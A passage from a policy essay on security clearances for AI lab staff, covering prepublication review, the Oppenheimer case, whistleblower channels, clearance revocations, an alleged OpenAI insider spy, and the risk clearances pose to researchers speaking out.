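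### What a cleared researcher may publish

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, an angry book about the CIA's conduct during the fall of Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, without hearing oral argument, that the government could take everything he had earned from the book.

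Lab staff would have different obligations depending on which agreement they signed. The standard nondisclosure agreement for classified information lasts for life unless the government releases the signer, but it doesn't require signers to submit every manuscript for review. The agreement for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires them to submit anything that contains or describes SCI, or that relates to the activities that produce it. The government promises to respond within 30 working days.

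Suppose an engineer at Larkspur, the invented company, helps the NSA interpret its secret hacking test and later moves to a university. She wants to publish a paper on why such tests miss certain attacks. If her work with the NSA was in a compartment, she has to send the draft to the government first. The reviewers may object to a sentence that other researchers have already published, because information can stay classified even after someone leaks or guesses it. She also has to remember whether she learned each fact in a secure room or from a conference talk. A cautious person might drop the subject to avoid these difficulties.

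Five former officials challenged the prepublication review system as vague and slow, but a federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021. The government has a real interest in review, since a former insider can give away a secret without meaning to. But AI safety depends more than most fields on quick publication, and a review lasting 30 working days would delay a paper by about six weeks.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

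Researchers can tolerate limits on publishing, but losing access for giving unwelcome advice would be worse. The most famous case is that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos.

Four years after J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb, William Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had recently left his job running the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned communist friends and relatives, whom the commission had known about when it cleared him in 1947. One accused him of continuing to oppose the hydrogen bomb after Truman had ordered it.

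A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in spring 1954. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers and passing on what it heard. The lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave during some testimony, and the commission's lawyer could surprise Oppenheimer with documents they hadn't seen. The board found him loyal and discreet with secrets but voted 2 to 1 against him. The commission agreed by 4 to 1 on June 29, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

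The majority of the Atomic Energy Commission said it denied Robert Oppenheimer a security clearance in 1954 because of his associations and "defects" of character, not to punish him for his advice. It had some basis for this, since he had admitted lying to army security officers in 1943 about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union. But the commission could have protected its secrets by waiting a day and not renewing his contract. The timing suggests that at least some of the people involved wanted to discredit him as an adviser.

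In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, saying the commission had violated its own rules.

Contractors' employees have more protection now. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance, and then his job, because of statements by people he was never allowed to question. Eisenhower responded with an order that gave these employees a right to written reasons and, in most cases, a hearing. An agency head can still bypass the procedure on national security grounds.

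Courts offer less help to someone challenging the clearance decision itself. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the submarine facility case, the Navy had refused the clearance mainly because of old criminal convictions. The Supreme Court wrote that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". Judges will consider whether an agency followed its own procedures, and sometimes whether it violated the Constitution, but they generally won't decide whether a person is trustworthy.

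In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the civilian cyber agency CISA and vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump also ordered clearances suspended for people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees had them, and Krebs resigned within days. A lab with hundreds of cleared researchers would have far more to lose if its chief executive annoyed a president.

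Courts may limit the government's power to revoke clearances. In December 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, after Trump revoked it without the usual individual review. But the ruling was preliminary, and a researcher on a six-month project can't wait years for a final one.

### Where a worried employee can go

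When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on its exit agreements, OpenAI dropped the threat to take away shares. Bad publicity can push a company to release people from a contract, but it doesn't remove the risk of prison for an employee who discloses classified information without permission.

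| Who hears the complaint | Uncleared employee, company secrets | Cleared employee, classified facts |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists or the public | May lose the job or face a lawsuit | May face prosecution |
| Congress | Any member or aide | Usually an inspector general first, then the intelligence committees |
| California's attorney general | State law has protected some safety staff since January 2026 | Staff there would need clearances and a need to know |
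| A lawyer | Any lawyer, in confidence | A cleared lawyer, with the agency's permission |

A 1998 law covering employees of the intelligence agencies and their contractors provides the main route for classified complaints. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it looks credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees, after telling the agency and following its directions on how to do so securely. Other laws forbid officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation.

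The procedure failed in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, didn't send it to the congressional intelligence committees within the required seven days. The committees learned of the complaint from the inspector general, whom Trump fired the following April.

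Complaints about AI might not fit the intelligence whistleblower law well. It covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress about intelligence activities, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". A researcher's complaint that a model is too dangerous to train may sound like a difference of opinion. The law may not cover a lab employee at all if her company has no intelligence contract and she holds a clearance only so that the NSA can brief her.

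Uncleared employees have gaps in their protection too. California's law covers only some staff and only certain dangers and violations. But uncleared employees can at least give their side publicly. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers published a letter giving their account of the dismissals and criticizing how abrupt they were, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. If the disputed material had been classified, they might have been unable to describe what they were accused of sharing.

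### Spies and independent voices

That same month the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, and accused him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). He has pleaded not guilty.

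If the allegations are true, a clearance requirement would have kept him out of any classified work, since he wasn't a citizen. Export rules might not have, because they treat permanent residents much like citizens, and he had been a permanent resident since 2020. According to a court filing cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him, which is the kind of contact clearance investigators ask about.

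Vetting can also miss spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with a security clearance, passed two polygraphs while selling secrets to Moscow. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that China also recruits American citizens with family or financial ties to the mainland, whom a citizenship rule would not screen out.

OpenAI's own security practices may have mattered more than its employees' nationality. Anyone at the company who could access its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express, and staff had complained about lax security for years. By July 2025, OpenAI had started to tighten its security. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, describes "information tenting", which reduces the number of employees who may see or discuss sensitive projects. A company can restrict access this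 way, and log who opens what, without the government vetting its staff.

Clearances would probably add modest protection if given to most staff and more if given to the few who could copy the weights. The better argument for clearances is that each lab should have someone who can hear what the NSA knows. A cleared security chief can learn that a foreign service has targeted a particular data center, and a cleared evaluator can tell the NSA that its test is measuring the wrong thing. These jobs need only a few people, but those people still need information they are allowed to share with uncleared colleagues.

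The risk to independent voices grows with the number of cleared staff. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". This added to the pressure on Congress described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

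A clearance wouldn't have made either statement illegal, since neither relied on classified information. But some of the 1,300 signers might have hesitated if their jobs had depended on an approval that the president's appointees could withdraw, and no one would know how many people had decided not to sign. A lab could reduce that pressure by requiring clearances for only a few roles and promising that anyone who loses one can move to uncleared work at the same pay, but under Aschenbrenner's plan there would be little uncleared work.
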